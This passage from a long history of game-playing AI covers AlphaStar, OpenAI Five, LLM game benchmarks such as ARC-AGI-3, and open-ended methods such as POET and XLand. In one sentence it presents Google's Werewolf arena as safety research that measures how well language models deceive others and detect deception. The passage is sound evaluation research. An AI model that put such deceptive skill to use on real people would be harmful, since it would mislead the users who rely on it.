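DeepMind's league contained agents whose task was to find such opponents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) lists three types of agent for each of the game's three races, the armies a player can choose. Main agents try to beat everyone, including themselves and saved copies of earlier agents. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses across the whole league. In the simplified game, an exploiter would learn to defend every time. Anyone who expands will beat that strategy, but it forces the main agent to attack early less often. As in rock-paper-scissors, only an even mixture of attacking early, expanding and defending leaves an exploiter nothing to gain.

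DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to the network trained on human games. This gave them a reasonable starting point for finding new weaknesses and kept the league's opponents more varied. As Narvekar and colleagues point out, the changing mix of opponents acted as a curriculum for the main agents. Researchers designed the three roles, but the agents produced the strategies that made up the curriculum.

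StarCraft II is harder than a game with only three strategies because skill and choice of strategy both matter. Managing an economy efficiently helps against every opponent, while an early attack helps only against some. Yang and colleagues note that storing every possible strategy would prevent cycles in a three-strategy game, but that in many real tasks the collecting would never end. The exploiters in a league may not find every weakness, so a main agent that survives the league may still have some.

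League training also takes a lot of compute. One run lasted 14 days and used 16 of Google's TPU chips for each agent, and each agent played up to 200 years of game time.

### The dispute over speed and the camera

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, as Stokel-Walker (2019) reported in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*. It played only the Protoss race and used a different agent for each game, so neither player could get used to one opponent.

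People argued about how much of AlphaStar's success came from good decisions. A human player has to move the camera to see different parts of the map, but AlphaStar could read information about everything visible to its side, anywhere on the map. It also sent its orders straight to the game, without a mouse.

According to Packt Hub, DeepMind's AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. It also shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as they did. Packt Hub takes these figures as proof that AlphaStar won through better strategy and control of its units, rather than through its speed or its view of the map.

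A program and a person can average the same number of actions per minute in StarCraft without having equal control. A short battle can decide a game, and a program could issue 1,000 actions a minute during a 30-second battle and 240 a minute for the rest of a ten-minute game, and still average about 280. People also spend some of their actions on clicks that do nothing useful, so a program with the same average may take more useful actions.

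DeepMind then trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019, AlphaStar's only loss in the series. The result fits the view that seeing the whole map had helped AlphaStar before, but it was one game against a different agent, and MaNa had already played five games against earlier ones.

For the next version, DeepMind (2019) worked with TLO to set tighter limits on how often AlphaStar could act. This version used the camera view and could play as all three races. Vinyals and colleagues explained that StarCraft's designers had built it around human limits on speed, so removing those limits would change the game. They reported that AlphaStar's peak action rate was now well below that of people.

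AlphaStar played online against human opponents and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race. Its rating was above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Up to one ranked player in 500 was therefore at least as good, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could beat the world's best. OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions only in a reduced version of Dota 2. AlphaStar played one-on-one StarCraft II without such restrictions, but its makers did not claim that it was the best player.

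OpenAI Five raised similar questions. In 2018 it reacted in 80 milliseconds, faster than any person. By the match with OG, its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests. It still received all the visible information at once, while its opponents had to click on things to check them. Berner and colleagues doubted that this gave it a significant advantage, but they did not test a version that lacked this access. In 2025, Elon Musk proposed a League of Legends match for his company's AI, with limits on its vision and speed.

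### Work on the games after 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019. It said it would keep using Dota 2 for research, but, like DeepMind, it later turned most of its attention to language models.

StarCraft researchers tried to get similar results with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source program that used a modified league and played only as Zerg, one of the game's three races. Its developers tested it against Master and Grandmaster players but could not give it an official rank, because that required Blizzard's permission. Few research groups could therefore compare their programs with AlphaStar on equal terms. Other researchers built programs in which one part plans the overall strategy and another controls individual units. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) covers this work and notes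 that StarCraft II supports up to 12 players, whereas AlphaStar played one-on-one matches.

### What carried over from the two games

Neither program could play the other's game. OpenAI Five's inputs described Dota heroes, items and buildings, and its outputs were Dota actions, so it could not even receive a StarCraft position. AlphaStar did not transfer fully between the races within StarCraft either, since DeepMind trained a separate agent for each one.

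OpenAI Five showed a limited form of agent transfer. It had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could also play on a team with people, which OpenAI had expected to need special training. Testers said they felt supported by the program. The transfer was limited because the game and the heroes were the same as in training.

AlphaStar's league was a more general idea. Vinyals and colleagues described their methods as "in principle applicable to other complex domains". *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) applies league training to large groups of simulated agents with different abilities. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that multi-agent reinforcement learning had solved relatively few real-world problems, and suggested using it to create realistic drivers for testing self-driving cars. But the league worked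 in StarCraft partly because one player's win is the other's loss, whereas drivers mostly have to cooperate, and driving customs differ from city to city.

OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard in 2018, when it said it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its use in real tasks. Its best evidence is a robot hand that it taught to turn a block in its fingers, using PPO and Rapid, the training software behind OpenAI Five. The network trained entirely in simulation and then controlled a physical hand. The algorithm and much of the software transferred from Dota to the robot.

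The robotics team also varied the simulated conditions at random, as the Dota team did with its heroes, so that the network could cope with differences between the simulation and the real hand. The two teams developed this technique at the same time, so it is not clear that the robotics team got it from the Dota work. GamesBeat also links the Dota work to Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that lets robots learn from failed attempts. That link is doubtful, because OpenAI researchers published the method in 2017, the year before OpenAI Five started training.

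PPO's most important later use was in language models. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared answers from the model, and a second network learned to predict which ones they would prefer. These predictions served as the reward for PPO, as towers and gold had in Dota, and training made the preferred kinds of answer more likely.

OpenAI's researchers, however, had published PPO as a general method before OpenAI Five existed, though one of them, Filip Wolski, also worked on the Dota project. The project added evidence that PPO kept improving with far more computing power and could learn plans that took minutes to produce results. That may have made OpenAI more willing to use it elsewhere. But answering a question takes far fewer steps than a Dota match, and PPO had already worked on other tasks, so the language-model researchers had good reason to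 try it even without OpenAI Five.

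## Language models overtake the game programs and return to games, 2019 to 2026

After StarCraft II, researchers proposed several games as the next grand challenge but never agreed on one. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, creates a new dungeon every time, and most players never finish it. Diplomacy has seven players who negotiate alliances and can break them. Minecraft lets players build whatever they like, so researchers had to pick a goal, usually mining a diamond.

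These games lack some of the qualities that made chess and Go attractive targets. Hanabi players share one score, so there is no champion to defeat, and NetHack and Minecraft aren't normally contests. Diplomacy came closest to having those qualities. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero placed in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league. It used a language model to write its messages and a planning program to choose its moves. Meta announced it eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

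The laboratories that could afford another project on the scale of AlphaStar were putting more and more of their computing into language models, which could already do many different things. This was probably a more important reason than a lack of champions.

### What models learned from text

OpenAI presented its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, two months before OpenAI Five beat OG. A model of this kind trains on a huge collection of text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

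loss = −log *p*(next token | earlier tokens)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 if the model gives the actual next token a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gives it 50%. Nobody has to write a simulator or decide what to reward, because the text already contains the correct next token.

The text also contains translations, sums, computer code and commentaries on chess games, and a model that predicts all of it well has to learn something about each. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could often do a task after reading a description and a few examples, without any change to its weights. The same network translated sentences, answered questions and did short sums. No game-winning program had shown agent transfer on this scale. GPT-3 also had 175 billion weights, about 1,100 times as many as OpenAI Five.

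It is debatable how much of this is transfer, because text from the internet includes examples of most things people ask a model to do. A task that is new to the user may have appeared in the model's training data. Language models also rely on human records even more than AlphaStar did, although AlphaGo Zero had shown not long before that a Go program could do without them.

Robot control is harder to explain this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version scored 27.6%, and most systems built to control robots also scored lower than Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into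 a game console. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games, but he still found many tasks in which parts of its work were much worse than people's.

### Sutton, Karpathy and Hassabis on the game years

Richard Sutton published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, in March 2019. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods using more computation later overtake those programs. He expected two methods, search and learning, to keep improving as computers got faster. His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he wrote that researchers had spent years adding human knowledge that turned out to matter less than computation.

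The history of the game programs broadly supports his argument, but some details don't. DeepMind removed more human knowledge at each step from AlphaGo to MuZero, and its programs kept getting stronger. But Deep Blue also depended on knowledge from chess experts, and AlphaGo Zero on a redesigned network. Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that people were still contributing their ingenuity, now through the design of networks.

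Language models improve with computation across a wide range of tasks, as Sutton's essay would predict, but they get their knowledge from what people have written, which makes them an awkward case for him. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he treated it as an open question whether they are an example of his lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

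Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that the field's early concentration on games had been a misstep, including at OpenAI. He had always doubted that games would lead to a system that could do, for example, an accountant's work. He bases this view partly on his own work on Universe, a 2016 OpenAI project in which programs used games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. His agent worked on web pages, where pressing keys and clicking at random rarely earned a reward, so it used a great deal of computing and learned little. He thinks it lacked the knowledge that a network now gets from text, and points out that developers build today's computer-using agents on top of language models.

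One failed project is weak evidence, but AlphaStar, which started by imitating people, also supports Karpathy's argument. His argument is strongest as a claim about the order in which to do the work. It doesn't show that the game research was wasted, because researchers used Atari and other simulated tasks to develop much of the reinforcement learning they now apply to language models.

Demis Hassabis thinks the game methods are still an ingredient of general AI. He told *Wired* in 2023 that Gemini would combine some strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models. The best evidence from DeepMind for this view is AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method.

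Evidence also came from outside his company. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a pretrained language model by reinforcement learning, using a variant of PPO, on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not get it to work at scale, because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game and DeepSeek found it difficult to train a network to judge unfinished answers. Trial and error with an automatic score therefore carried over to language models much more clearly than AlphaGo's search method did.

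### Pokémon and the software around the model

Laboratories soon began using games to test language models they had built for other purposes. In February 2025 Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from 1996. The game waits for the player's input, so even a slow model can play it. Claude won three of the eight badges a player collects on the way to the end, whereas an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

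A language model can't play a video game without a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Anthropic's harness for Claude supplied the screen image, a basic memory and functions for pressing buttons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had more help when it finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025. Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, had written a harness that read information from the game's memory and let the model call on other copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. The first complete run took 813 hours, and a second, after Zhang improved the harness, took about half as long. Gemini got much further than Claude, but the harnesses differed too much for the runs to show which model played better.

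Later models needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, using only the picture on the screen. The internet is full of guides to Pokémon, so the model may have learned much of what to do from its training data. It also succeeded in a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, which is better evidence that it could cope with something new.

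### Chess again, then Werewolf and poker

In August 2025 Google launched Game Arena on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. Language models play against each other in the arena, beginning with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that models are approaching full marks on many fixed tests and may have seen the answers in training. A game gets harder as the opponent gets stronger, so it remains a useful test as models improve.

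OpenAI's o3 won an eight-model knockout exhibition, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0. The permanent ranking is based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Google conceded at the start that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat all the models "without a doubt". Nearly thirty years after Deep Blue, the most general AI systems still could not match the best specialised programs at chess, but the game was still useful to the laboratories for comparing models.

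The arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. In Werewolf, the players talk to one another and vote, and most of them try to identify a few who are secretly on the other side. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) presents Werewolf partly as safety research, because it shows how well a model can deceive others and detect deception without anyone coming to harm. The poker contest used two-player no-limit hold'em, the game at which Libratus had beaten specialists in 2017.

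Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in chess and Werewolf. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* placed them at the top of all the rankings, but the poker tournament had just begun when Kelly's announcement appeared, and its leaderboard was still two days away. Google has an obvious interest in the result, but it has published the code for the games and the harnesses, so others can at least inspect the conditions.

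Kelly also writes that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, and cites their written reasoning about pawn structure and king safety. That reasoning is weak evidence of how they choose moves, because a model trained on thousands of chess books can write about king safety whether or not it affected the choice.

Elon Musk's challenge to T1, the world champions in League of Legends, would have brought back the older kind of contest, in which a program plays human champions. Under his terms, Grok 5 would watch a monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person. These limits address the complaints about AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map. T1 accepted, and its best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he expected to win. According to International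 Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the two sides had not confirmed a date as of April 2026. There seem to be no later reports that the match took place.

### A hundred games from the app stores

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, wanted a test that covered far more than a few famous games. They argue that people invent games as small versions of real-world activities, and so have in effect built up a curriculum for living in the world. On their view, a system that could learn any game people might design and enjoy, as fast as a person does, would have something close to human general intelligence.

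The researchers started with popular games on Apple's App Store and Steam, and kept those that a person can play within a few minutes and that have a measurable score. A language model then wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections, 4.7 times on average. Each game took about half an hour to produce. In a separate check, people judged the copies' mechanics to be much closer to those of the originals than to those of other games.

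For the comparison, 106 people each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also played. Since models are too slow for real-time play, the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its actions for the next second. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, and the best model averaged 8.5. Models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

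The 8.5 does not mean that the best model played a typical game at 8.5% of human level. In 30–40% of the games, models got almost nowhere, scoring below 1% of the human median. In most of the others, they reached 10–30%. Ying and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which stops a few enormous scores from dominating but gives near-failures a lot of weight. A model that scored 30 in two-thirds of the games and 1, the lowest score allowed, in the remaining third would get

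30^(2/3) × 1^(1/3) ≈ 9.7

whereas its ordinary average would be about 20. Either way, the models were far behind people.

The models did worst in games that depend on memory, planning and working out how the game behaves. Slow reactions were probably not the main cause, because the models did no better in puzzles and turn-based games that require little coordination. But Ying and colleagues tested only one harness, in which the models kept track of earlier events through a written scratchpad and recent screenshots, so the harness may have caused some of the memory failures. The games are also mostly simple and casual, and stronger models have appeared since.

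### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games designed to test AI. François Chollet's first ARC test, from 2019, consisted of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each of the two later versions was a response to weaknesses that progress on the previous one had exposed, which makes the series a benchmark ladder. ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version, which is interactive, on 25 March 2026, along with competitions on it and the previous version offering $2 million in prizes.

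The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions. It has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. ARC Prize has made 25 games public, uses another 55 for its own tests and reserves 55 more for the competition.

The score measures how quickly a player learns, in actions. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. For a game with *L* levels, of which the player completes the first *k*,

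score = min( Σₖ *l* / Σ_L *l* , Σₖ *l* × min(1.15, (*h*ₗ/*a*ₗ)²) / Σ_L *l* )

where Σₖ adds up levels 1 to *k* and Σ_L levels 1 to *L*. Here *h*ₗ is the human baseline for level *l* and *a*ₗ is the number of actions the player took. Suppose a game has four levels, and a program completes three. It matches the human baseline on the first and needs twice as many actions on the second and third, so each of those earns a quarter of its value. The score is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 10 = 22.5%, although the program finished three-quarters of the levels. Squaring the ratio makes it expensive to try actions at random. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions in the game count.

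According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. These figures are not on the same scale, because "all" means that every game is solvable, not that an ordinary person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The Decoder reported at the launch that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck in at least one level, where a wrong guess at the start put the best result out of reach. The foundation later changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed each level, which made it easier to match.

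The first scores were tiny. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at the launch with 0.37%, while R&D World gives the later starting figure of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. Then progress became very fast:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
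| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to start afresh at every move. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and, once the record grew long, its oldest moves. When they ran the model again with its reasoning preserved and older material summarised, its score on the public games nearly tripled to 38.3%. It also produced only a sixth as much output, since it no longer had to work out the game every turn. The Decoder compared the score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is not fair because OpenAI had used the public games and its own harness.

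In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both kinds of harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency for longer, but found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

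The 62.7% is the right figure for measuring progress since March or ranking Astra against rivals, because all of them used the same simple interface. The 99.9% seems more appropriate for comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and the extra software contained no knowledge of the games. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

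Neither figure establishes that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize explicitly declined to claim that it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that the evidence is lacking. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals. Chollet's argument about skill gained through practice also applies, because developers could have had their models practise on puzzles like the 25 public ones, even though the tested games were secret. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

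Researchers still disagree about what had held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that the difficulty is perceiving the grid, not planning. It reports a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where a program has one graphics chip, nine hours and no internet connection. In July, ARC Prize had given the first interim award in that competition to a small language model that turns the grid into Python variables and writes code to play. Ying and colleagues had blamed memory, planning and rule learning. OpenAI's experiment is the most direct evidence so far, because it changed only what the model could remember. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, since the model still scored only 38.3%, and errors of perception and planning could account for much of the shortfall.

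### Training language models on games

Researchers have also begun to train language models on games in the hope of making them better at other tasks. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues had models play simple text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single bet. They then tested the models on mathematics and general reasoning without training them on either.

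After practising only Kuhn poker through self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 expert game records helped less, and self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. The researchers found that the model used some of the same methods in poker and in mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

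The training could go badly wrong. The two seats in a game are not equally good, and in Kuhn poker the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play. Liu, Guertler and colleagues therefore judged each result against the average for that seat:

advantage = reward − average reward for this game and this seat

Without the separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics got worse. *RAGEN*, another 2025 study, trained language models on simple puzzle games and found a similar collapse, in which the models' reasoning became repetitive and they stopped improving.

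After training on poker, the same network did better at mathematics, a kind of agent transfer that Deep Blue and AlphaStar never achieved. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text. The poker training may have taught it to reason, or made it more likely to use reasoning it had already learned from text.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the latter. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier model from the same family, with random rewards. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the training task was valuable. In *SPIRAL*, a model already trained extensively in reasoning improved by only 2.0% on average.

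## Programs that set their own tasks, 2007 to 2026

People created checkers, Atari games, StarCraft II and ARC-AGI-3, and people decided to move from one to the next. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use the term "problem problem" for the difficulty of producing enough new environments for AI research. They compare this work to designing video games and argue that researchers can't keep increasing the supply this way. An agent stops improving once it has learned everything there is to learn from its environment, however good its learning method is.

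### Endless opponents, the same rules

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Go for one player, who puts black stones on an empty 19×19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to fill the edge with 72 stones, which enclose the other 289 points. Once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. Each player's progress now gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term autocurriculum for this process.

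Self-play gives a program endless opponents, but always under the same rules. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the POET algorithm in 2019, wrote that no amount of competition at Go would produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics. They wanted an algorithm that would invent problems as well as solve them.

The claim about Go is hard to dispute for a program that starts from nothing, since a Go board contains no information about poetry, but it is less certain for a program that has already learned a great deal. Language models that had learned mathematics from text did somewhat better at it after practising a tiny form of poker against themselves.

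Self-play can also stop producing new problems within a single game if the players cycle through the same few strategies. Leibo and colleagues cite a study that found a cycle of wins among versions of AlphaGo and Zen, an earlier Go program. DeepMind built its StarCraft league to prevent such cycles, but people designed the league.

Self-play kept producing new ideas in chess and Go for a long time, but Leibo and colleagues doubted that autocurricula would supply enough variety to solve the problem problem. They pointed out that animals also compete but don't accumulate inventions as people do. They suspected that people escape the cycles because human cultures preserve what earlier generations worked out.

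### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, had already described a program that invents its own tasks and can't forget how to do the old ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, took the idea from babies, who try things out and lose interest once they know what will happen. PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to its problem-solving program at the same time. It accepts the first pair for which it can show three things:

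1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can do it.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

PowerPlay then restarts the search from the changed solver. The first tasks may be trivial, such as copying an input to the output. Once the solver can do that, PowerPlay has to find a different task, because copying no longer meets the first condition. If the solver has learned a general method, many similar tasks no longer meet it either.

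Checking the third condition can take a lot of computing, since any change might damage an old skill. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses, so that PowerPlay retests only the tasks that use the part it changed. But this could lead the program to solve every trivial new task with a separate, previously unused part of the solver. He expects limited storage to prevent this eventually, and thinks reuse will often begin earlier because a task that builds on existing code is quicker to find. Doing an old task faster or with less memory also counts as a new task.

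None of the three conditions requires a task to be useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that self-made tasks may not help with problems from outside, and may even slow the program down. The search is also greedy, so a supply of easy tasks can delay harder ones that would be more useful later. In the first experiments, neural networks kept adding tasks and reused earlier skills, but their success on problems they had invented is weak evidence that they could solve problems set by others. Schmidhuber proposes that people insert their own tasks from time to time, which means people would again choose part of the curriculum.

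### How POET builds obstacle courses

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, works in a two-dimensional simulation where a two-legged walker must cross an obstacle course. A neural network controls the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points, which requires it to move fairly efficiently.

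The algorithm begins with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four steps:

1. **Create.** When a walker scores 200 or more, POET may copy its course and change the settings at random. These control the width of gaps, the height of tree stumps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.
2. **Filter.** POET tries an existing walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to courses that differ most from those it already has. It keeps up to 20 active courses in the main experiments, and removes the oldest to make room.
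3. **Optimise.** Each walker trains on its own course.
4. **Transfer.** POET regularly tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the walker already there, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

For the training step, POET uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the final score of each attempt. It makes 512 copies of the network, changes the weights of each copy slightly at random, and has them all walk the course. The new weights are

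θ + (α / *n*σ) × Σ *E*(θ + σε*ᵢ*) ε*ᵢ*, summing over the *n* copies

Here θ stands for the current weights, ε*ᵢ* for the random change in copy *i*, σ for the size of the changes, *E* for the score and α for the size of the training step. Suppose there are only two copies, and one weight goes up in the first and down by the same amount in the second. If the first copy scores 300 and the second 100, the sum for that weight is positive, so the training step raises it.

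A course becomes difficult through many small changes. The widest gap starts at 0.8 units and changes by 0.4 at a time, so it takes at least 13 increases to reach 6 units. That is twice the maximum in the standard hard version of this walking task. The filter keeps each change small enough that a walker has some chance of learning the new course.

### POET compared with training on the final course

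Wang and colleagues took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and made five attempts to train new walkers directly on each with the same optimisation method. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, below the 230 needed for success. The walkers typically learned to move forward and then stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

The POET experiments also included a simple curriculum. A walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, every obstacle setting had an even chance of moving one step closer to the target course. The walker received as much training as POET had spent on the whole line of courses leading to the same target. Walkers trained this way often solved the easiest class of target courses but failed on the two harder classes.

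Both comparisons used courses that POET had already solved. They show that POET could solve courses the other methods couldn't, but not how well it would do on a course someone had chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee success on a particular target. The curriculum also came from a fixed rule with random steps, and a person who watched the walkers fail might have designed a better one.

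The clearest evidence for POET's approach comes from runs without transfers, which solved none of the courses in the hardest class, while the full version solved some in each of its three runs. The full version checked about 19,000 times per run whether a walker from another course should replace the current one, and replaced it about half the time.

One transfer improved results even on an easy course, flat ground, where a walker had learned to move forward in a crouch. A copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and after several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349 points. The original walker reached 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to stand. A curriculum that only goes from easy to hard would not have produced this improvement, because the walker had to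 learn the harder course before it could do well on the easier one.

### AI-generating algorithms and XLand

POET could make its courses harder, but every course was still a strip of ground for the same walker. The course settings had maximum values, and a walker of fixed size can jump only so far. Jeff Clune, who had helped develop POET, pointed out in *AI-GAs* (2019) that POET's simulator could not create a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. He wanted to automate much more than obstacle courses.

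Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn how to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. They would have to find the structure of the neural network, the method by which it learns, and the environments it learns in. He considered the environments the hardest and least-studied part. He was optimistic mainly because learned systems had often replaced hand-designed ones, as in computer vision. He also cited biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone planning the steps. He called for AI researchers to adopt the project as a grand challenge.

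Evolution proves that such a process can succeed, but it took a whole planet and billions of years. Clune expected researchers to make the process much more efficient, but said no one knew whether that would be enough. He thought this path would probably reach general AI before the usual method of designing the parts by hand, though he was very uncertain. Since then, the most general AI systems have learned mainly from text written by people, not from worlds generated by algorithms. Clune had suggested combining the two, with a generator that would create tasks from videos, textbooks and existing benchmarks on the internet.

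An algorithm that generates environments needs a way to choose which ones to keep. Clune rejects keeping those that raise the learner's score on an intelligence test, because the score may give no guidance for most of the process. He repeats an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman that nobody could breed bacteria into intelligent beings by selecting the ones with the best IQ scores, because all of them would fail the test completely.

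Clune's own proposal sets two conditions for a new environment. An agent that has trained in earlier environments should learn the new one faster than a beginner, and it should still have something to learn there. The first condition rules out environments that have nothing in common with the others, and the second rules out those that are already too easy or still too hard. He presented this as an idea for researchers to test, and left open how to ensure that the resulting skills would be useful to people.

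DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D environment, had a much more varied set of tasks than POET. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how software generated both the worlds and the multiplayer games that agents played in them. DeepMind trained the agents in successive generations with deep reinforcement learning, and each generation learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

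DeepMind judged the agents on tasks it had kept out of their training. It wanted agents with broad ability, so it looked at percentiles of their scores instead of relying on an average, which can hide complete failures. Suppose one agent scores 100% on 80 of 100 tasks and 0% on the other 20, while a second scores 60% on all of them. The first has the higher average, 80% against 60%, but its score at the tenth percentile is 0%, while the second's is 60%.

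The best agents showed some ability on all the held-out tasks except a small percentage that were impossible for people too. With a little more training, they also adapted to complex tasks outside the range they had trained on. They transferred their skills much more broadly than AlphaGo or AlphaStar did. But most of the held-out tasks came from the same simulator, so they tested whether an agent could handle a new game in a familiar kind of world.

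DeepMind's later agent AdA, which trained on an expanded version of XLand, also hit this limit. According to Hughes and colleagues, its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training because its network was too small and its tasks weren't varied enough. A larger network and more tasks helped, but DeepMind's researchers had to supply them.

### Novelty and learnability

The word "open-ended" had meant different things to different researchers. Hughes and colleagues tried to make it precise by imagining an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what will come later. The things might be aircraft designs, obstacle courses or successive versions of a Go program. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and let *E* stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended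 for this observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > *E*[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
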